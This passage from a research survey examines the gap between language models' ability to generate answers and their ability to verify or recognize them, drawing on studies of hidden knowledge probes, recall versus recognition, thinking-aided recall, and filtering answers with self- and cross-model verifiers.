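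Unclear instructions do not seem to be the problem. Giving the LLaMA-2 Chat models two or three times as many worked examples brought no consistent gain, and neither did adding explanations to the examples. Two older models from Google's Flan family did better, gaining 4 to 6 points on trivia and on the questions about misconceptions. They first learned to reconstruct missing parts of a text, whereas most language models learn to predict the next token. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this difference matters, but caution that the models' training differed in other ways too.

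### Later models

Some newer models still have this problem. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked models to write an example or a counterexample of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then asked in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 percent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from random verdicts. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which generate reasoning before answering, contradicted themselves in 2 percent or less. Reasoning cannot fully explain the lower rates, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, which does not reason first, was below 5 percent.

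A contradiction does not show whether the model wrote a bad example or misjudged a good one, and a model that makes the same mistake both times looks consistent. In a harder test, the models wrote new questions, gave each one an answer meant to be correct and another meant to be slightly wrong, and then graded the answers. o3-mini's grades differed from the intended ones a third of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that people who understood the concept would not make, but they did not test people to see whether the tasks were too hard.

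In some settings, reasoning models show the reverse of the paradox. *When Reasoning Beats Scale* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 was good at judging proposed steps in a planning system but worse at proposing them than smaller models that do not reason first. Across models, the two abilities tend to rise together. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) found a strong correlation between solving mathematics and coding problems and finding errors in solutions, although GPT-4o was better at finding errors than its problem-solving would suggest. But *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to solve problems better did not correspondingly improve its checking of its own solutions.

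Recent models miss many of their own correct answers, but they choose among their answers better than chance, so they are far from producing answers with no ability to judge them. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had GPT-5.4-mini write eight answers to each of 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. At least one answer was correct on 54.7 percent of the problems, and the model picked a correct one on 41.9 percent. Jain calculates that this recovers 36 percent of the possible improvement over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt succeeded about 35 percent of the time. The model's selection therefore added about 7 percentage points, and perfect selection would have added almost 13 more.

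### Verdicts that a model does not express

Asking a model whether an answer is right tests both whether it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones and whether it can express that distinction in a reply. A verdict is absent if nothing in the model separates right answers from wrong ones, and unexpressed if something does but the model's reply to a direct question does not reflect it. In the Hamiltonian experiment, the verdicts existed only as a ratio between two models' probabilities, so anyone who simply asked Pythia-1B whether a tour was correct could easily have missed them.

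*Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether a base model, which has no training to follow instructions, could judge solutions well enough to train itself. The researchers first reported that verdicts were absent and then had to revise this. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 51 AIME problems that it had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each. This is worse than guessing, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer about two-thirds of the time. The researchers registered the test and its criteria in advance. The model failed every criterion, and they cancelled a planned experiment on a larger model.

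They then compared models from five families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on correct solutions and corrupted copies. For each, they measured how probable the model found the final answer after reading the solution. The difference was close to zero everywhere, and they concluded that models of this type had a general limit. According to *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, another account of the same work, a reviewer then noticed that the corrupted copies still contained the original final answer. A model could copy it from either version, so the measurement could not reveal whether the errors in between had made any difference. (This account cites the Generative AI Paradox for the idea that models judge better than they produce, which is the opposite of what West and colleagues proposed.)

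Four follow-up tests on eleven models led to a different conclusion. In two of them, every model responded differently to correct and corrupted solutions on every problem. One of the four measured how improbable each token was to the model and found a signal where the researchers had inserted the error. But when the researchers asked for an explicit yes or no, only some model families could tell the solutions apart. All the Qwen models and all the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs passed, while the base versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 barely distinguished the solutions. In a model with 7 billion parameters, training to follow instructions made the difference between verdicts on correct and corrupted solutions more than five times as large.

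The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 base model on 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts. Five minutes of training raised its score for separating correct from corrupted solutions from zero to 2.67, enough to pass. A thousand examples cannot teach much competition mathematics, so the training probably connected a signal already in the model to the words "yes" and "no". It might also have taught the model what corrupted solutions typically look like. Testing the trained model on a different kind of mistake would help distinguish these explanations.

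Still, the signal found in every model is weaker evidence of checking than it may seem. An altered token can be improbable simply because it does not fit the line before it, much as a reader may notice a misprint in a proof without following the argument. A model's own mistakes lack this clue, since the model generated those tokens itself. The four tests also came after the registered test had failed, and they do not change that result. The base model could not produce the correct solutions it needed to train itself on hard problems.

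Models can also fail to give a verdict because nobody asks for one. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) tested models on science questions with faulty premises. Without a hint, only GPT-4 noticed the fault in more than 30 percent of cases, but hints in the prompt raised the models' scores considerably. Many models went straight to the arithmetic, as in a problem about cards where they calculated 543 − 561 + 111 = 93 without checking whether such numbers of cards were possible.

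Even when a model states a verdict, that verdict may reflect something other than correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that the confidence that reasoning models report depends mainly on whether they go on to commit to the answer, and less on whether it is right. The models' choices about whether to answer still carried some information about correctness, since in every condition they declined 5 to 26 percentage points more often when their answer was wrong than when it was right.

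## Recalling a fact and recognizing it

Psychologists once explained recall as a two-step process in which a person brings possible answers to mind and then recognizes the right one, acting first as a generator and then as a verifier. Recall can fail at either step, but recognition requires only the second, which would explain why people usually recognize more than they recall. The theory also implies that nobody can recall a word they would fail to recognize.

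Tulving and Thomson (1973), in *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory*, found that people can recall words they fail to recognize. Their participants studied pairs of loosely related words, such as "glue" and "chair", and had to remember the second word. Later they wrote down whatever came to mind in response to new cues such as "table", and often wrote "chair". When asked which of the words they had written were ones they had studied, they missed many. But when they saw the original cues again, such as "glue", they recalled many of the words they had just failed to recognize. Tulving and Thomson concluded that a cue works if the person stored it along with the word when learning it. The word itself is usually an excellent cue, but in this experiment the original cues often worked better.

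A person with a word on the tip of their tongue is sure they know it but cannot produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) points out that thinking of related things, or of the setting in which they learned the word, often brings it back. Language models also fail to produce facts they have stored, though the paper does not claim that they remember as people do. Researchers can test what a model has stored in ways that are impossible with people.

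### Ranking answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models store more facts than they express. To answer this, they defined knowledge as the ability to rank answers. For a question $q$, they collect correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and a scoring method uses information from the model to give each answer a number. How well the model knows the answer, according to that method, is

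$$K(q) = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer}}$$

Random scores give a $K$ of about one half, and perfect knowledge means a $K$ of 1. Gekhman and colleagues prefer $K$ to grading a single answer, which can depend on the wording of the question or on how the model samples tokens. A model that knows where the Empire State Building is should also rate both "NYC" and "New York City" above any other city.

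Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores, computed from the model's output probabilities: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The internal score came from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations after the model has processed the question and a proposed answer. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than every external score does, by a statistically significant margin.

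The experiment tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) on about 1,700 questions. Each question asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because these questions have one clear answer that is hard to guess. The researchers drew 1,000 answers to each question from each model, and a larger model from another family marked them right or wrong. For the 64 percent of questions where the reference answer was not among the 1,000, the researchers added it by hand.

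One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's answers received these scores:

| Proposed answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | near 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
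| BMW engines | No | near 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | near 0 | near 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By the model's probability of writing each answer, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" ranks above none. When asked directly, the model rates "Volvo Buses" highly, but it gives "BMW Group" the same rating, and a tie does not count as a correct ranking. Only the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. Even so, it would work poorly for judging single answers, because it gives both correct ones less than a 50 percent chance of being correct.

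Across all three models and all four kinds of question, the probe ranked answers better than the best external score. Its average relative advantage was 40 percent, as when $K$ rises from 0.50 to 0.70. The advantage ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma, and nobody has explained the difference. Asking the model whether an answer was correct always gave a better ranking than the probability of writing the answer, so external scores alone showed part of the difference between recognizing an answer and producing it.

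For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The probe still ranked the reference answer first in some of these cases, or 9 percent of all questions. That figure fell to 7.2 percent when the test also required the model to have less than a 1 percent chance of writing the reference answer. The model might still produce some of these answers with more attempts, since an answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance at each attempt has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 1,000 attempts. But a user who asked even a hundred times would conclude that the model doesn't know.

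### Is the knowledge in the model or in the probe?

A probe learns from examples, so it might itself contain the facts it is tested on. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues' definition forbids fitting the scoring method to those facts. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps, such as a training question about a person who was the answer to a test question. The probe is also very simple, since it only computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability. It did almost as well with half the training questions, which suggests it didn't work by accumulating facts. The probe therefore could not have learned who builds the Volvo B58 from its own training.

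The probe could have learned more general patterns, though. An author's name often fits the language of the book's title, and a model's activations may reflect this fit even if the model has never stored who wrote the book. A probe that picks up such patterns uses information from the model, but that information only supports a good guess about the author. Using wrong answers that the model itself found plausible limits this problem.

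Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe only on questions that the model answered correctly when it took the most likely token at each step. If they had included questions that the model could not answer, the probe might have learned to tell easy questions from hard ones. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question, sampled at a high temperature. The correct answers were probably also the more likely ones, so the probe might have learned to favor likely answers. That cannot explain the 9 percent, because in those cases the model almost never writes the answer that the probe ranks first.

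A harder objection is that the reference answer may rank first because of some difference unrelated to correctness, since it comes from a database and the model wrote all the other candidates. The training pairs make this worry more serious because, to save effort, the researchers kept only correct answers that matched the database's wording but let wrong answers take any form. The probe might therefore have learned to prefer names written in the style of a database.

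Some of the evidence counts against this explanation. When every sampled answer was wrong, the probe put the reference answer first only about one time in six (9 of 56), so it did not overwhelmingly favor inserted answers. That rate is still far above chance, since the questions about spouses had more than 200 different wrong answers each on average. When the researchers inserted nothing, choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score was also right more often than choosing the one the model was most likely to write. The study lacks a test with wrong answers from the same database that the model never wrote. If the probe put the name of a random record label first nearly as often as the right one, the 9 percent would mean little. The probe's overall advantage is better supported than the claim that a model can know an answer perfectly and never produce it.

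The definition counts knowledge as hidden only if the probe beats every possible external score, but nobody can test all of them. A better question might get the model to express what the probe found. Calderon and colleagues suggest that, in the right context, a model would express much of what seems hidden inside it.

### Learning, forgetting and updating

A model's ability to produce a fact depends heavily on how often it saw the fact in training, not just on the model's size or the question's wording. Outsiders cannot find out how often a commercial model saw a fact, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts and taught them to eight open models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One of the facts was that a remedy called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models trained on ten different statements of each fact but never saw the test questions. After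 every pass through the statements, the researchers asked the models to produce the facts and to judge proposed answers.

Every model learned to judge the facts before it could produce them. The gap between the two abilities usually shrank as both approached their maximum, but the smallest Phi-4 model still had a gap when training ended. Developers would not have noticed the gap from the training loss, the measure of error they usually watch, because the loss could fall steadily while the gap appeared, peaked and disappeared.

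When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, the models forgot in the opposite order. Their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off well above zero. It levelled off higher in larger models and in models that had been trained on the invented facts for longer.

Judging in these tests may have been easier than it sounds. To check that the models were not approving every claim about Hoibalbali, the researchers asked whether it cures malaria. A model trained on text about malaria can reject this without having learned what Hoibalbali does cure. It might accept the true claim, that Hoibalbali cures Axzazari disease, just because the two strange names seem to belong together. Proposing a different invented remedy for Axzazari disease would test this, but Davidson and colleagues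 avoided such pairs because, in their view, whether one imaginary drug cures an imaginary disease has no well-defined answer. Their results show that a sense of familiarity comes early and lasts, but not how precise it is.

Updating a fact also separated the two abilities. When the researchers replaced an answer with a new one in all ten statements and continued training, the models soon produced only the new answer, but when asked to judge, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a multi-verse state. It is not surprising, since no statement said that the old answer had become false, and news about real changes often leaves this out too. For a fact that has changed, asking a model for the answer can therefore be more reliable than asking whether a given answer is right. The singles chart is a milder, real-life example. The two commercial models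 that the researchers tested were worst at rejecting a song that had held the place in question just one week earlier or later, and they improved as the gap grew.

For facts that have not changed, asking a model to check an answer can be much more useful than asking it for one. In the dispute over a basketball score from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produces the right score half the time, but accepts 80 percent of right scores and rejects 88 percent of wrong ones. If the two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the right score in 70 percent of disputes (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in 2.4 percent (0.20 × 0.12). In the other 27 percent, it accepts both or neither. So when it accepts exactly one score, that score is right 97 percent of the time. Real disputes may be harder to settle, because the study made its wrong scores by changing the true ones by a random number of points, and a wrong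 score from another language model might be harder to reject. For all three kinds of data in the study (share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers), GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash made the same wrong judgments more often than they would have by chance.

### Why filtering hardly helps with trivia

Song and colleagues' results seem to contradict all this. They tested whether filtering could improve models' answers to Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. For each of 3,610 questions, they drew 128 answers from a model and kept those it rated most likely to be correct. The largest Qwen-2 model was correct 41.5 percent of the time before filtering and gained 0.28 percentage points. No Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point, and most of the older Qwen-1.5 models lost accuracy. Song and colleagues had expected checking to add almost nothing because,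 in their view, a model can answer a factual question only if it learned the fact in training, and judging an answer requires the same fact.

Davidson and colleagues reply that the questions may concern facts so familiar that the models had already learned both to produce and to judge them. That fits poorly with the Qwen-2 models' accuracy, which ranged from 6.5 to 41.5 percent and would have been much higher if they had learned most of these facts.

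A better explanation is that the studies measured different things. Song and colleagues let a model choose among its own answers, while Davidson and colleagues showed a model correct answers it might never have written. If a model gives the same wrong score for a basketball game every time, filtering its answers doesn't help, but it might still accept the right score if a user proposed it.

In *Inside-Out*, taking the most likely token at each step gave a correct answer 21.2 percent of the time, averaged over the three models. Letting the probe choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7 percent. When the researchers added the reference answer wherever it was missing from the samples, the probe chose correctly 32.0 percent of the time. The probe therefore improved accuracy by only 2.5 points instead of a possible 10.8 because the models did not generate the other correct answers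 it would have chosen. The probe's own errors also lowered accuracy, since a perfect verifier would have reached 44.3 percent with the sampled answers alone.

Filtering gained more than this comparison suggests if the gain is measured as Song and colleagues define it. Their baseline is the average accuracy of the sampled answers, which was 13.3 percent in *Inside-Out*, so the probe gained 10.4 points. But choosing the most frequent answer gained 8.7 points without any verdicts. Gekhman and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which produces many unlikely wrong answers that any sensible rule removes. Song and colleagues used 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, so there were fewer of these answers to remove. They also took each verdict from a single forward pass. Their result is good evidence that this kind of filtering does little for trivia, but it cannot show that models fail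 to recognize answers they don't produce.

### Stored facts that a question fails to bring up

Tulving and Thomson's participants needed the cue they had seen when they learned the word. Calderon and colleagues tested language models in a similar way. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and showed each model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. The model then had to continue the text or answer a question about it, without thinking first. If more than half of its gradable answers in either task were right, they counted the fact as encoded, meaning stored in the model.

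A fact counted as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the article. Two questions followed the article's direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two reversed it (which band first played at the Boardwalk?), with two wordings for each direction. The model had to get all four right more than half the time. Four multiple-choice versions of the questions tested recognition. Testing 13 models with eight answers per question, and with thinking both on and off, produced about 4.5 million answers.

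The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 26 to 34 percent without thinking. Increasing model size improved storage more than recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts a model had not encoded fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion, while the share it had encoded but could not recall without thinking rose to as much as 40 percent.

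Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would encode 99 percent of facts but know only 66 percent, even though the tests were equally hard. Results for the same fact are surely correlated, which makes this effect smaller. The comparisons between similar questions don't have this effect, and they point to a real problem with recall.

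Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the articles and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6 percent of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3 percent of the encoded obscure ones. Researchers had usually assumed that models get obscure facts wrong because they never stored them. This is still often true of small models, but for the largest ones the main difficulty now seems to be recall, at least for facts that appear in Wikipedia.

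The direction of the question also affected recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts when questions followed the order of the article and 74 percent when they reversed it. Earlier work had called this weakness the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" often cannot answer what B is. In multiple choice, however, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. If models stored the link in one direction only, reverse questions should have been harder in this format too. The models could recognize Oasis as the answer in cases where they could not recall it.

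Multiple choice can overstate recognition, because a model can sometimes rule out the three wrong options without knowing the answer. The wrong options for reverse questions may also have been easier to reject. Still, these results agree with what *Inside-Out* found by reading activations, although Calderon and colleagues needed only the models' answers. Wording made no detectable difference in any of their 104 statistical comparisons, so the models were not just failing to understand unusual phrasing.

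### How thinking helps recall

Calderon and colleagues found that, in models built for thinking, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall without it, and no more than 20 percent of the facts that the model had not encoded. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2.

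This is puzzling, because a model can't calculate the name of a club. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that let users switch thinking on or off. They used two sets of 1,000 factual questions. One was SimpleQA-Verified, which contains difficult and mostly obscure questions, and the other contained the four kinds of question used in *Inside-Out*. Thinking raised pass@k at every number of attempts up to 100, and in some cases almost doubled it. Thinking therefore made some answers reachable that had hardly ever appeared without it. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones.

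Some of the help comes from computation alone. The researchers replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the other set. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the benefit did not come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. The model evidently uses the extra forward passes to retrieve facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler but became steadily worse with 4,000 or more.

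Ordinary thinking still did better than filler of any length, which suggests that its content matters as well. Much of that content consists of facts related to the question. When asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, the model named the wrong king. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The researchers then took the facts from its thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking switched off. With these facts it named the right king, while with filler of the same length it named the seventh. Across all the questions, such lists of facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking. Related facts seem to work as cues, much as they do for a person with a word on the tip of the tongue.

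A model's own cues can also lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used the same model, with web search on, to check each fact in the thinking separately. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 percent of the answers were correct when every fact was right, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was wrong. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between samples for the same question. That does not prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, since a sample that went wrong for another reason may contain both. False facts can still help identify answers that are more likely to be wrong. Keeping only samples that contained facts, all of them correct, raised expected accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent.

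These results appear to conflict with those of Davidson and colleagues, who found that more reasoning effort did not help GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3 produce more facts and did not close the gap between judging and producing. But Davidson and colleagues compared low effort with medium effort, so the models could think in both conditions, while Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, made both kinds of comparison on two sets of trivia questions. Preventing models from thinking lowered their accuracy by 6.9 points on average. Telling models that already thought by default to "think step-by-step" raised it by only 0.8 points. The first stretch of thinking seems to provide most of the benefit, just as filler helps only up to a certain length.

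The kind of fact probably matters too. Thinking rarely helps a model recall a fact it has not stored, and it may never have stored the score of an ordinary basketball game or the numbers from an old lottery draw. Even when thinking improves recall, it may not close the gap, because thinking can also make the model better at judging answers.

Improving how a model thinks may help it more than having it think longer. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on trivia questions and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose from 60.1 to 70.0 percent on new questions from the same set and from 30.7 to 34.9 percent on Natural Questions, while its thinking grew only from about 94 to 107 tokens. The researchers saw no consistent improvement in what it wrote, though it sometimes reached the right answer sooner. On SimpleQA, the same training raised accuracy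 only from 3.5 to 4.1 percent, which was not statistically significant. A model of this size probably never stored most of the facts that SimpleQA tests.

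## How the gap changes with the task, the difficulty and the models

Filtering hardly improves a model's answers to trivia questions, but it can nearly triple the same model's success at Sudoku. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps, and checking takes little effort for different reasons in each, which partly explains the difference.

With facts, a memory too weak to produce an answer can still sway a model's judgment of whether a proposed answer is correct. With computational answers, such as a pair of factors, the verifier needs a procedure rather than a memory. That skill is harder to trace than a fact because it seems to draw on many scattered training examples, while a fact comes from particular sentences. In aesthetic cases, the verifier judges a finished work and doesn't have to find the words. Models can prefer a stronger model's writing to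 their own without being able to match it, as Davidson and colleagues note. But people disagree about which writing is better, so nobody can measure an aesthetic gap as cleanly as the other two.

### What makes an answer cheap to check

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 blog post by Jason Wei, compares how long various tasks take to do and to check. A crossword takes far longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long either way. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to program, though any visitor can quickly tell whether it works. However, visitors can check only what they see, and a security flaw or a fault that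 appears only when millions of people log in at once is much harder to find.

Preparation can make checking easier. Someone who knows no mathematics can mark a mathematics competition with an answer key, and a programmer with a good set of test cases can check code without reading through it. How hard it is to check an answer therefore depends on what the verifier has at hand as well as on the task. In both examples, somebody did the hard part earlier, by solving the problems or working out what the program should do.

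Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, and calls this the "verifier's law". The best tasks for this are ones where everyone agrees on how good a solution is, and where many solutions can be checked at once, quickly and accurately, and ranked by quality. One such task is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. Google's AlphaEvolve made progress on it by proposing solutions and keeping the better ones. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. This is weaker support than it seems, because researchers prefer benchmarks they can mark easily, so there is little record of how well AI does on tasks that are hard to check.

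Small changes to a claim can change how much work it takes to check. Confirming that a route between two towns is 70 kilometres long only requires adding up its roads. Confirming that no route is shorter takes more work, but it doesn't require examining every other route. Suppose each town on the map has a number, and the numbers at the two ends of any road differ by no more than the road's length. Every route between the two towns must then be at least as long as the difference between their numbers. If that difference is 70, the 70-kilometre route is the shortest, and checking this takes one subtraction per road. Such a set of numbers is called a dual certificate, which Zhou and colleagues cite as an example of easy verification. For the shortest tour through all the towns, nobody knows of a type of certificate that is always short.

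Similarly, one faulty step is enough to show that a proof fails, and once someone has pointed it out, others can usually confirm it quickly. But to establish that a proof has no error, a reader has to check every step and supply any reasons left out. Judging a step with such gaps can take as much work as writing it.

### When a simple check is hard for a model

In a 4×4 Sudoku, each row, column and 2×2 box must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Checking a completed grid means verifying twelve groups of four numbers and confirming that the starting numbers are unchanged. Song and colleagues had models solve 288 of these puzzles and then filter their own solutions, using written reasoning for both. The models were base models from 2024 or earlier, much weaker than current ones.

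| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy | Gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | +17.0 points |

Only the largest model gained. Song and colleagues found clear gains in two other model families, but only at 70 billion parameters or more. The smaller models' low accuracy does not explain this. If all the puzzles were equally hard, the 72-billion model's rise from 8.8 to 25.8 percent would mean that it was about 3.6 times as likely to accept a correct grid as a wrong one. With the same ratio, the 7-billion model would have risen from 2.1 to 7.1 percent. It did not gain, so its verdicts evidently carried almost no information about which grids were correct.

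Complexity theory is of little help here because it describes how work grows with the size of a problem. Solving Sudoku takes enormously more work as the grid grows, but only 288 valid 4×4 grids exist, and a program could try them all in an instant. The difficulty for a model depends on how many steps it must carry out without a mistake. If it judges each of the twelve rows, columns and boxes correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the rest, it will judge all twelve correctly only 54 percent of the time, and one false alarm is enough to make it reject a correct grid.

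Song and colleagues suggest that practice also matters, since the models' training data included plenty of checked mathematics but few checked Sudokus. This was a guess after the fact, but Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles gives it some support. A model with only about a billion parameters learned to rank tours after training on 1,000 pairs of them.

On school mathematics, the gain depended less sharply on size. When Song and colleagues used written scores to filter answers to GSM8K, the relative gap, which adjusts for the room left for improvement, rose steadily with the computation used to train the model. They conjecture that each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same number of points, though that number differs between model families. The plain gap showed no such trend, because larger models verify better but have fewer mistakes left to remove. In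 the Qwen-2 family, filtering by the probability of "Correct" gained 3.4, 5.3, 4.7 and 2.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest.

### Harder problems and stronger generators

Zhou and colleagues separated the effects of the problem, the generator and the verifier by having 15 models, ranging from one with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, judge one another's solutions. They used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions testing academic knowledge and 901 that required reasoning about a text or a scientific question. They measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models.

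Verifiers accepted correct solutions more often on easier problems, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected followed no clear pattern. After reading examples, Zhou and colleagues suspect that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, the verifier's own answer is likely to be wrong, which would lead it to reject a correct one.

A little algebra shows how such a verifier would behave. Suppose that it solves the problem with probability $s$, whatever the proposed answer, and accepts the proposal only if the two answers match. Let $m$ be the chance that the verifier's answer, when wrong, is the same as a wrong proposal. Its true and false positive rates are then

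$$\tau = s, \qquad \varphi = (1-s)\,m$$

When the answer can be any number, two wrong answers seldom match, so $m$, the chance that they do, is low. If $m$ is 5 percent, a verifier that solves only 20 percent of the problems accepts 20 percent of correct answers and 4 percent of wrong ones. It rejects most correct answers, but the answers it accepts are much more likely to be right than unfiltered ones. If the question is multiple choice and one wrong option is so tempting that $m$ is 60 percent, the same verifier accepts 48 percent of wrong answers and still only 20 percent of correct ones, so filtering makes results worse. This may be why verifiers did worse than chance on the hardest reasoning questions in the study, which were multiple choice, but not on the hardest mathematics problems.

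The generator's strength mainly affected how many mistakes the verifier missed. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, caught most of a weak model's errors but few of a strong one's. Zhou and colleagues compared only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so harder problems alone don't explain the difference. In the examples they read, weak generators contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. A verifier that looks for inconsistencies will miss errors like these from strong generators.

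Song and colleagues had found the same pattern with fewer models. The gain from filtering rose as the verifier grew and fell as the generator grew, with the other model held fixed. Using a small model to check a large one sometimes did not help.

Even if mistakes stayed equally easy to catch, the gain would not be the same for every generator. For fixed true and false positive rates, it is largest when the generator's accuracy is

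$$p^{*} = \frac{\sqrt{\varphi}}{\sqrt{\tau} + \sqrt{\varphi}}$$

The verifier that accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones gained 20 points with the weak generator and 6 with the strong one. Its largest possible gain, 24 points, would come with a generator that is right 38 percent of the time. The gain is smaller at both extremes because a very weak generator produces few correct answers to select and a very strong one makes few mistakes to filter out.

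Both effects help weaker generators catch up with stronger ones. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points.

Better problem solvers are generally better verifiers, but Zhou and colleagues found that the strength of this relationship depends on the problem's difficulty. On medium problems, where 40 to 50 percent of attempts succeeded, verifiers' balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with their own success rate at solving problems. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at around 65 percent, even for verifiers that solved many more problems overall. On easy problems, it rose linearly until verifiers' success rate reached about 90 percent, after which small differences in problem-solving ability went with large differences in verification accuracy. Replacing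 the small Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as verifier therefore made little difference on very hard or very easy problems, or with strong generators. In those cases, both verifiers produced gains of about 10 points at most.

### Checking one's own answers and another model's

Lu and colleagues compared what models gain from checking their own answers, those of other models in their family and those of unrelated models. They tested 37 models on nine tasks and measured verifier gain, the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of other families. Models that solved more problems were no better at improving their own answers and were more likely to accept their own mistakes.

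One explanation is that similar models make similar mistakes. Lu and colleagues converted solutions into lists of numbers that represent their content and measured how close two models' solutions were. The closer the solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted.

The advantage of outside verifiers is probably smaller than these averages suggest, though. When a strong model checks other families, it is mostly checking weaker generators, so the mistakes are more numerous and easier to catch than when it checks itself. Isolating the effect of similarity would require keeping the generator fixed and comparing equally capable verifiers, some related to it and some not.

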